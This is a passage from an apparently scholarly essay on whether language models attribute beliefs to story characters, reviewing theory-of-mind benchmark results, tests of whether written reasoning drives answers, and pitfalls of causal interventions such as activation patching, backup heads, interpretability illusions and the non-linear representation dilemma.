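Saxena and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in October 2026 and found the gap again. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so details of the testing procedure evidently affect the scores. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Showing the model a related question with its answer raised it to 66.0% but lowered the judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. Both scores should have risen if the example had simply strengthened a state that drives both answers.

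The gap between the two kinds of question also depends on the test. On OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories, it was never more than 8.5 percentage points. On DynToM, where characters' mental states change over several scenes, the researchers gave three models a table of those states. The best model still answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly, so these models lacked more than information about the characters' minds.

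Stronger models do better, at least when they have to act on a belief themselves. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, put 28 models in a text-based game. Players watch objects being moved between containers, but sometimes a player leaves the room. Then one player has to name the contents of a container, and the model can tell a player something, ask for information, or pass. Telling or asking takes half a point off the score, so the model should inform a teammate who has a false belief and pass if the teammate is right. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the best recent ones matched the human participants on tasks about other players' knowledge and beliefs. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect.

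Ackerman also compared reports with actions. Without written reasoning, a group of models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 correctly named the content of a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time. The models averaged only 64.3% when they had to choose an action based on whether the teammate's belief was true or false. They had understood the rules, because their average rose to 97.4% when they were given a list of what each player knew or believed. But the two scores aren't quite comparable, because the 99.7% covers only false beliefs. Many of the wrong actions involved telling a teammate something the teammate already knew, so a habit of telling could account for much of the gap.

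Another result suggests that the successful models do track beliefs. Their accuracy fell when the stories included more changes in what players knew or believed, but adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Gu and colleagues count predicting someone's behaviour as applying theory of mind. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, draw the line elsewhere. They call the ability to predict others *literal theory of mind*, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them *functional theory of mind*. They measure the functional kind by regret, the reward a player misses over *T* rounds:

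*regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)*

Here *r\*ₜ* is the reward the best possible strategy against that partner would earn in round *t*, and *rₜ* is the reward the model earned.

The simplest test was rock, paper, scissors against a partner who plays the same move 100 times in a row. A player who chooses at random has a regret of about 1 per round. Llama-2-70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97. If it had played the best response to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted just 63.7% of the moves correctly.

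Predicting a partner who always plays rock requires no insight into beliefs, so these results provide little evidence about belief-attributing states. They do show that a model's stated prediction may not guide its own choices. For the breadth condition, predictions of other people's actions matter more than the model's own play, since a spectator who foresees a chess player's every move can attribute beliefs to that player and still play chess badly.

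Riemer and colleagues also reject the causal-role requirement, at least for engineering purposes. They note that a model could predict someone perfectly from a variable that only correlates with what that person is considering, and they think this makes no practical difference.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested whether changing a model's internal state changes its actions. They trained linear probes to read the model's estimate of hidden facts about a game, such as how often the opponent plays each move, and then steered the model along the probes' directions. In repeated two-player games, steering moved the model's choices towards the target in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, steering gpt-oss-20b worked at about the rate expected by chance. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt strongly influenced the models'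 choices but did not reliably earn them more points. In about 95% of the repeated games, the best response to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's own play.

These states are the model's own estimates, not beliefs it attributes to the opponent. The steering could also be weak because the probes' directions capture only part of what the model uses, as Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, largely closed the gap between its stated estimates and its play when there were two possible actions, but the gap reopened with three.

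*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a system designed to predict people's actions from the beliefs it infers they hold, and reports that manipulating those inferred beliefs systematically changes the predictions. This shows that a link between inferred beliefs and predicted actions can be built into a system, but not that ordinary language models have one.

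### Beliefs that a model writes down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might write "Sally didn't see the move, so she still thinks the marble is in the basket", and it can then attend to that sentence as it generates later tokens. De Haan and colleagues saw reasoning models take a character's perspective this way without being told to. Part of the model's attribution of a belief to the character may therefore be in the text it writes.

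Written reasoning does not always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than comparable models without it, although they improved dramatically on one benchmark when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. And even when a model writes down the right belief and then answers correctly, the answer may not depend on what it wrote. Researchers test this in several ways:

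- *Truncation*: stop the reasoning early and make the model answer at once.
- *Error insertion*: change a number or a step, and see whether the answer changes.
- *Resampling*: generate many continuations with and without a particular sentence, and compare how often each answer occurs.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) truncated the reasoning of three open-weight models after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence in its answer at each point. They then looked for the largest jump in confidence from one sentence to the next. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so a single sentence usually settled the answer. Gemma-4-26B reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of its reasoning on average, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models often went on to question and recheck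 the answer, but this had almost no effect on it.

The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the decisive sentence, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. When they altered half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. So corrupting the later text can change the answer, even though that text normally changes nothing. The ordinary-operation condition rests on this distinction, and a test that only inserts errors can overstate how much a sentence matters.

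Error insertion can also understate how much the written reasoning influences the answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models often recover from altered reasoning by expressing doubt and returning to a correct path. An unchanged answer may therefore mean that the model detected the error, not that it ignored the text. *CRoS* (2026) points out that truncation removes information along with the reasoning step, so a changed answer may only reflect the loss of that information.

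*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, generated 100 responses to each of 50 queries to reduce the role of chance, and counted how often an expected item still appeared. It concluded that the reasoning influences the output.

Studies disagree about when written reasoning most affects a model's answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that its causal role depends on how hard the task is, while Scalena and colleagues found that model family has a stronger effect. If difficulty does matter, a written sentence about Sally may often have no effect on the answer, because models can answer questions about her story without written reasoning. Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that models can solve this way and used tasks in maths, logic and science, so their percentages can't be applied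 to belief stories.

### Can a sentence be the state?

A sentence the model writes can in principle be a belief-attributing state. The model processes it through activations at its tokens, just as it processes the story. Later answers of any kind can draw on the sentence, which makes it a good candidate for a single state that drives reports, predictions and reasoning. But its meaning in English doesn't determine how the model uses it. The model might write that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket and then use only the word "basket".

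The four questions about Sally could test this. In half the runs, the researcher would write into the model's reasoning that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and in the other half that she thinks it is in the box. The story should leave open whether she saw the move, so that the model has no reason to correct either sentence. If the model uses the sentence as a statement of her belief, the four answers should change as in the table, while the answer about where the marble really is should stay the same. A model that only copied the container's name from the sentence would get the hat question wrong.

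Training a model to write such sentences does not guarantee that it uses them. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026), Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues trained small models to write a rule before answering, for example that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. They averaged 74.2% across four benchmarks, compared with 67.0% for models trained to reason freely. But the training rewarded only the format and the right answer, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the rule caused the answer. Adding rules from larger models to the story generally helped GPT-4o-mini, so the rules did carry useful information.

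In HopTrace, a method from You and colleagues, the model only converts a story into written records of each character's perspective, and a separate solver works out the nested belief from them. The records therefore determine the answer by design, but the model and the solver produce the attribution together.

When a model writes that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, it has already answered the false-belief question, so the sentence can't have produced that answer. Whether the model attributed a belief to Sally in writing the sentence depends on the hidden states that produced it. Even if the sentence came from a memorised template, it could still make the model's later predictions reflect Sally's belief.

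Patching could trace both steps, but the published patching studies of belief use open-weight models and short answers. Even the study by You and colleagues, which used fairly recent models, examined only answers given without written reasoning. The studies by Scalena and Sobotka and their colleagues include reasoning models but don't examine beliefs attributed to characters. Outside researchers can't access the activations of the strongest closed models, so for those models the evidence that one state drives both reports and predictions has to come from behaviour.

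## When an intervention misses a cause or creates one

Overwriting a model's activations can lead researchers to miss a real cause or infer a false one. If the model still answers "basket" after researchers overwrite a state, the dependence condition looks unmet, even though the state may help produce that answer when left alone. The new activations may also change the answer through parts of the network that do nothing when the model processes the story undisturbed. The dependence condition then looks met, although the ordinary-operation condition fails.

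### Causes that make no difference

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, but the bottle would have shattered without it. Philosophers call this *preemption*, where one cause produces the effect and prevents another from producing it. In *overdetermination*, both rocks hit at once, each hard enough to break the bottle, so removing either throw alone would not change the outcome.

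Causal dependence leaves out some causes, so David Lewis, in *Causation* (1973), counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences connects them. Suppose an assassin shoots a politician while a second assassin waits in case the first loses his nerve. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's decision. But it depends on the bullet in mid-air, because by then the second assassin has put his gun away, and the bullet depends on the decision. The case of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle is harder, because Billy's rock is still on its way when Suzy's lands. Using chains to identify causes is also risky in neural networks, where, according to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, dependence generally doesn't carry over from one link to the next.

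Ned Hall concluded in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that people use "cause" for two different relations. An effect *depends* on a cause if it would not have happened without it, and a cause *produces* an effect if the right sort of process connects them. Suzy's throw produces the shattering even though the shattering doesn't depend on it. The dependence condition corresponds to Hall's first relation. The ordinary-operation condition is closer to the second, because it concerns the process that actually produced the answer.

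Later accounts, including one by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, count Suzy's throw as a cause by holding part of the actual situation fixed. Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. The dependence condition already requires changing the state "while holding the rest fixed", and in a neural network the result can depend on what is held fixed.

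### Heads that take over

Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model must supply the recipient's name. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Three *name mover* heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the final position.

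When the researchers switched off the name movers by replacing their outputs with averages, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, began copying the name instead. The case resembles the two assassins because the name movers do the copying in an ordinary run, but switching them off barely affects the answer.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model recalling facts and named it the *Hydra effect*. When they removed the output of one attention layer, a later layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might lead it to develop backups.

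A researcher can handle backups as Halpern and Pearl handle Billy's rock, by holding the backup heads' outputs at their values from the ordinary run while switching off the name movers. Replacing a state rather than erasing it also helps. If a researcher erases the representation of Sally's belief, a backup might supply "basket" from some other source. Changing the representation so that Sally thinks the marble is in the box makes other heads promote "box", which counteracts the backup's effect.

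An intervention can also miss a cause that works only in combination with others. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used distributed alignment search to look for the same name-position signal. Swapping a direction in the combined attention output of layer 8 gave the predicted answer 48% of the time, but no single head in that layer scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20%. In layer 9, the strongest name mover also scored 0% alone, and it took up to 11 of the layer's 12 heads to get close to the best score.

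Part of the reason is that interchange intervention accuracy counts only swaps that flip the answer. In this task, the right name leads by about 3.5 logits on average, or odds of 33 to 1. A swap that halves this lead still leaves odds of nearly 6 to 1, so it counts as a failure, even though two or three such swaps together might change the answer. Measuring the change in logit difference would show how much each swap contributes.

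### One component, two verdicts

Whether a patch reveals a cause also depends on which run receives it. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish *denoising*, which copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, from *noising*, which copies them from the corrupted run into the clean one. Suppose that components A and B are both on when Sally misses the move and both off when she sees it. In an OR gate, the model answers "basket" if at least one of them is on. In an AND gate, it answers "basket" only if both are. If we call the story in which she misses the move clean, patching A alone gives these results:

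| | Sally misses the move (A on, B on) | Sally sees the move (A off, B off) | Denoising: turn A on in the second run | Noising: turn A off in the first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | basket | box | basket (changed) | basket (unchanged) |
| AND gate | basket | box | box (unchanged) | box (changed) |

Denoising detects A in the OR gate and misses it in the AND gate, while noising does the opposite. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. Both results depend on the other component keeping the value it has in the run that receives the patch.

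In belief experiments, "clean" and "corrupted" are arbitrary labels, because both stories are ordinary and have right answers. An OR gate for "basket" is an AND gate for "box", since the model outputs "box" only if components A and B are both off. So researchers who swap in only one direction may find or miss a component depending on which story they chose as the base.

The visibility experiments of Prakash and colleagues showed the AND pattern in the middle layers, where only patching both places at once worked. If they had tried only single patches, neither place would have seemed to matter at those layers.

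A null result therefore doesn't refute a causal role. It becomes informative when researchers have patched in both directions, patched components in groups, held possible backups fixed, and still found that the logits hardly change. But freezing the backups while the name movers are switched off combines activations that no sentence would produce together, and the network may then do things it never does otherwise.

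### A route that opens only under the patch

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network to show how a patch can create a cause. The network takes a number *x* and sets its three hidden units to (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is

*output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3*

so it simply returns *x*. Unit 1 cannot affect the output. Unit 2 is *dormant*: it is always zero, but would affect the output if it were not. Only unit 3 carries the input to the output.

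With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the value along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The 1 comes from unit 3, which the patch leaves unchanged, and the 4 comes from unit 2, which is zero for every input unless patched. The output is what we would expect if the direction held the input, but the patch produced it by using a difference in unit 1, which does not affect the output, to activate unit 2.

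Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small, in the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the name-position signal, one in layer 8's feed-forward block, which contributes little to the task, and one in the residual stream after that layer. The feed-forward block computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. The residual stream has no such dimensions, so in their place they used the dimensions that the name movers cannot read.

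| What they swapped | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

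A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. In the feed-forward block, swapping one direction cut the lead almost in half, but swapping everything in the block, including that direction, slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output also eliminated most of its effect, as it would in the tiny network. The search could even find a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is safer because everything earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through it.

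### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the feed-forward result an "interpretability illusion". Wu and colleagues reject the label and show that a good direction can fail one of the tests for it. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the input, and swapping its value changes the output from 1 to 5. But its direction also has a part that cannot affect the output, because changes in units 2 and 3 can cancel out. Without that part, the swap produces only 1.8, so unit 3 would also count as an illusion under the test.

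Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They see a direction that flips 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets more than 90% right, as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed facts by fitting a separate direction to each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction might only make the model return the source answer, and that nobody tested it on other facts. They say such an effect, if established, would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

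The two sides have since moved closer together. Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) in publishing a revised version of the study. They kept the word "illusion" but added that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

For belief attribution, the label matters less than what the patch shows. Hidden structure that a patch can activate may be worth discovering, but it doesn't explain an answer the model gave without using that structure. The ordinary-operation condition has two requirements. The state must vary between ordinary runs in the way the patch changes it, and the patch's effect must pass through later components that also carry the state's effect in ordinary runs. Unit 2 fails the first requirement because it never varies in ordinary runs.

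Which runs count as "ordinary" also depends on the claim being tested. A pathway that is inactive in every story about Mary and John might be active when the model processes recipes or computer code. For a claim about Sally, the relevant runs are those in which the model answers questions about what characters believe.

### When a part does more than the whole

One way to detect a created cause is to compare the effect of swapping a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole vector at the same place. The whole vector includes that direction, so if swapping the direction alone has a larger effect, the rest of the vector must counteract it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen even without a second mechanism.

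If changing the story moves the activations by (1, 0), and the score for an answer rises by the sum of the two coordinates, then swapping the whole vector raises the score by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by about 1.21, because that swap also moves the second coordinate by 0.35, which the change of story doesn't. Swapping along the perpendicular direction as well would undo this extra movement and lower the score by 0.21. A search that rewards larger effects will favour directions like the halfway one, however the network normally computes the answer.

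Tanyel and Ayvaz compared swapping a single direction with swapping the whole vector at 18,221 places in six small models. At 16,489 of them, distributed alignment search with its usual training objective found a direction that had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector. At 4,300 places, swapping the direction changed the output even though swapping the whole vector had no significant positive effect, even when another part of the sentence was swapped too. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

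Swapping a learned direction sometimes had a much larger effect than swapping the whole vector. In a film review, swapping the whole vector at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of changing the review, while swapping only a learned direction had 86%. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers held later attention patterns fixed, so it had come mainly from changing where later heads attended. When they trained the search to match the whole vector's effect instead of maximising the direction's effect, most of the excess over the whole vector disappeared across the models.

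The comparison can miss a misleading direction, and it can cast doubt on one that the model uses. In the tiny network, the misleading direction has the same effect as swapping all three units, so the comparison would not reveal it. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream had a larger effect than the whole vector, 140.7% against 123.6%, although Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that the model uses it. An excess doesn't prove that a direction is spurious, but researchers shouldn't count the excess as evidence about how the network ordinarily works.

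### Activations no story would produce

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether patched activations resemble any that the network produces by itself. A simple geometrical argument suggests that they often won't. Suppose that natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, and that one input produces the point (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

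Grant and colleagues tested three common intervention methods: adding an average difference, rebuilding activations from a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses them as a few active features), and distributed alignment search. For the first, they replicated the vectors Feng and Steinhardt used to study binding. All three methods produced activations that were further from natural activations than natural activations were from each other. The researchers stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

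Divergence is harmless if the patch changes the activations only in ways that have no effect on later layers. It can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of a number, and the patch makes that number unusually large without changing its sign. Whether the divergence matters depends on the claim being tested. A patch that doesn't change a layer's total output may still undermine a claim about one of the units inside that layer.

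To show how divergence can do harm, Grant and colleagues constructed a network that takes four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and has three hidden units. Each unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, which is known as a ReLU:

*unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)*

*unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)*

*unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)*

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. There are two natural inputs of class A and two of class B. The average A input is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B input is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the average difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the B inputs gives the last two rows:

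| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

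The added vector turns both B inputs into A, but it works through a different unit for each. For the first input, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural inputs. For the second, unit 1 carries the change, with the same value of 0.25 that it has for a natural A input. The scores alone make the intervention look like a complete success, and they don't distinguish the hidden pathway through unit 3 from the ordinary one through unit 1.

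The researchers report that the change disappears if they move the patched activations to the nearest mixture of natural A inputs, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the change. The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because the same move also removes the change in the second case, where an ordinary unit carried it. In both cases, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A inputs, which scores 0, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

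A hidden pathway can also have effects that show up only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After the patch to the first B input, A and B tie at 0.25, which the network resolves in favour of A, while C scores the context value minus 0.5. The patch therefore appears to work in any test that keeps the context value below 0.75. Above 0.75, the network answers C, whereas without the patch it would do so only above 1.25.

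### Staying close to a natural run

The simplest safeguard is to use base and source stories that differ as little as possible, and to copy activations from a real run instead of constructing them. The model has then produced the copied vector itself, but the combination of that vector with the rest of the base run may still be unnatural. When Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped whole vectors at two words of a film review in Pythia-410m, the swap had about 120% of the effect of changing the entire input.

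Researchers can also measure how far the patched activations are from natural ones. Grant and colleagues mainly used the *earth mover's distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. Nadaf's software scales the distance by how much natural activations vary in each direction, then flags patches that both lie far from normal and have a large effect. But a small distance doesn't rule out a new route. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that swapping along a direction can open one even though it never moves the activations further than the difference between the two natural runs.

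A third approach builds closeness into the search. Distributed alignment search normally rewards a direction only for producing the predicted answer. Grant and colleagues added the *counterfactual latent loss*, which penalises patched activations for differing from a natural target:

*loss = ½‖h_patched − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h_patched, h_target)*

The target is the average of natural activations in which every variable has the value it should have after the swap. If the swap is supposed to change Sally's belief to "box" and leave the rest of her story unchanged, the target would come from stories in which a character in the same situation believes "box".

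In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, giving this loss a small weight reduced the distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial task, the researchers used the loss alone, and the distance along the relevant directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. The loss also helped when they found directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 searches, the distance during training accounted for about 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

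These results are promising, but the transfer tests used only artificial data, and the loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. An average can also be a poor target, as their ReLU network shows. So researchers still need to test patches across contexts. For beliefs, that means asking about Sally's actions, her surprise and the marble's real location after the same patch. These questions test the breadth condition and may also reveal a hidden pathway.

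### Which belief studies are most exposed

Swapping a whole vector between natural runs is the least likely kind of intervention to create a cause. When Prakash and colleagues did this at the final token, the model received activations it had computed for a very similar story. If the swaps had worked by activating a hidden pathway, that pathway would have had to produce "beer" after swaps in earlier layers and "tea" after swaps in later ones. Their swap at the character and container tokens is more likely to have created a cause, because they froze the drink tokens, which forced a mismatch between pointer and address that no natural story would produce. An accidental success is still unlikely, given the specific prediction of "beer".

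Full swaps of small components are more likely to miss causes. Sahin and colleagues patched Qwen's 1,920 attention heads one at a time, which could miss a head that has an effect only in combination with others or whose function another head can take over. This doesn't undermine their finding that many heads respond to out-of-date records of several kinds. They found no head that responds only to beliefs, but that is weak evidence that the model has no belief-specific state.

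Swapping selected directions can create causes, as Makelov and colleagues describe, especially when a search chose the directions for their effect on the answer. Prakash and colleagues have a good defence because swapping whole vectors at the same places gave the same answers. Steele and colleagues added an erasure test to their search. It gives direct evidence about how the model ordinarily works, although erasing a direction can also leave a model in an unnatural state. Swapping the whole vector at the same position in their study would be a useful comparison because it would show how much of the learned directions' effect the model produces with its own activations.

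Adding a vector is the intervention most at risk of creating a cause. Zhu and colleagues, Bortoletto and colleagues, and Chulo and Joshi all added vectors of adjustable strength, so nothing kept the resulting activations within their natural range. Sahin and colleagues needed four times the average difference to steer answers about true beliefs. In the ReLU network, even the unscaled average difference can work through a silent unit.

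BigToM has matched stories in which Noor does or doesn't see the milk change, which allows a better-controlled version of these experiments. A researcher could replace the outputs of Zhu and colleagues' 16 heads on one story with their outputs on the other, then compare the effect on the logits with that of the added vector. If the vector changes the logits much more than the swap does, its extra effect is not evidence of how those heads ordinarily contribute to answers about Noor's belief.

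## Whether causal abstraction can be satisfied by any network

Interchange interventions use an alignment map to match parts of a network to variables such as *Saw* and *Belief*. If researchers may use any map, almost any network might match almost any algorithm. Philosophers raised this worry about computation long before language models existed.

### Rocks, walls and word processors

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, that nearly every physical system implements nearly every computation. Searle's example was a wall. It contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must share the structure of WordStar, an early word processor.

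Suppose a program goes through three states: "Sally missed the move", "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" and "answer: basket". A rock warming in the sun also goes through three states between noon and 12:03. If we pair the rock's states with the program's in order, the rock counts as running the program. If such a pairing were enough to satisfy the causal-role requirement, the requirement would be worthless, because a rock would meet it.

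David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must also match what the program would have done given other inputs. If Sally had stayed to watch, the program would have output "box", and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. Chalmers also required the program's states to have separate parts, each with its own counterpart in the physical system, and the causal relations between the counterparts to match those between the parts. Geiger and colleagues see causal abstraction as a more precise version of this idea, since it requires the network and the algorithm to respond to interventions in the same way.

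### A map for every algorithm

That requirement turns out to be weaker than it looks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map gives a perfect match under interchange interventions. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as it is for texts.
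- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information if its numbers have unlimited precision.

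The alignment map can be any reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. The proof gives each set of activations that the network produces without intervention its own code number, and uses a map that writes that number into every new coordinate. For example, the story in which Sally misses the move from basket to box might become (17, 17), and the story in which she sees the move from drawer to shelf might become (42, 42). The first coordinate stands for *Saw*, and the second is the spare. Each number identifies a whole story, so the first coordinate alone determines the value of *Saw*.

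Swapping *Saw* now gives (42, 17). No story produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm predicts "box", so we choose activations from which the later layers output "box". The third assumption guarantees that some exist. There are infinitely many, because tiny changes to them don't change the answer, so every swapped pair can have its own. Once we have done this for every possible swap, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

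The map is a lookup table, much like the one in Block's conversation machine. Each swap seems to change whether Sally saw the move, but whoever built the map had already worked out what the network should answer after that swap.

### Perfect scores from untrained models

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether one could be found, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as alignment maps. One task used sentences like those about Mary and John. Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

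With non-linear maps, the IIA reached 100% in untrained, randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these models, because they cannot do the task. They can still score 100% because the IIA counts only runs with a swap, and in every such run the map can supply the right activations.

Sutter and colleagues then followed the largest model through its training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

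| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near perfect throughout, even before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Mostly near perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy |

As training went on, simpler maps became good enough. This suggests that training puts the variable into a form that is easier to read and change, a fact about the model that someone using only the eight-layer map would have missed.

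I think their most useful experiment, and a better guide than the untrained models, is one where the right algorithm was known. The task uses three pairs of items. The network should answer "yes" if the first and second pairs both match, or if the second and third pairs both match. An equivalent rule is that the second pair must match, along with at least one of the others. The researchers trained some networks to store the intermediate steps of the first rule and some to store those of the second, then tested both rules on each network.

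| Rule the network learned to use | Linear map, that rule | Linear map, other rule | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two combinations | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the rules |
| Second pair plus one other | about 100% | about 65% | 100% for both rules |

The linear map picked out the rule that the researchers had trained into the network, and the non-linear map could not.

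Suppose a flexible non-linear map gives an IIA of 100% for *Belief* in a language model. The dependence condition appears to hold, because swapping the supposed belief changes the answer exactly as predicted. But an untrained copy of the model might also score 100%. The result could reflect what the map learned about Sally stories, and the model might have nothing that plays the causal role of *Belief*.

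Testing the map on names it was not trained on gives some protection against finding an alignment in any network. When Sutter and colleagues did this, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, however complex the map. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

In the picture-matching task, the maps failed to learn one algorithm, which keeps a copy of the first picture and does all the comparing at the end. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million, probably because it was too small to hold the lookup table that the proof describes.

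### Several algorithms in one small network

The problem also arises with simple maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively, and matched variables to plain sets of neurons. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many algorithms can compute this from simpler steps. The researchers tested two and found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

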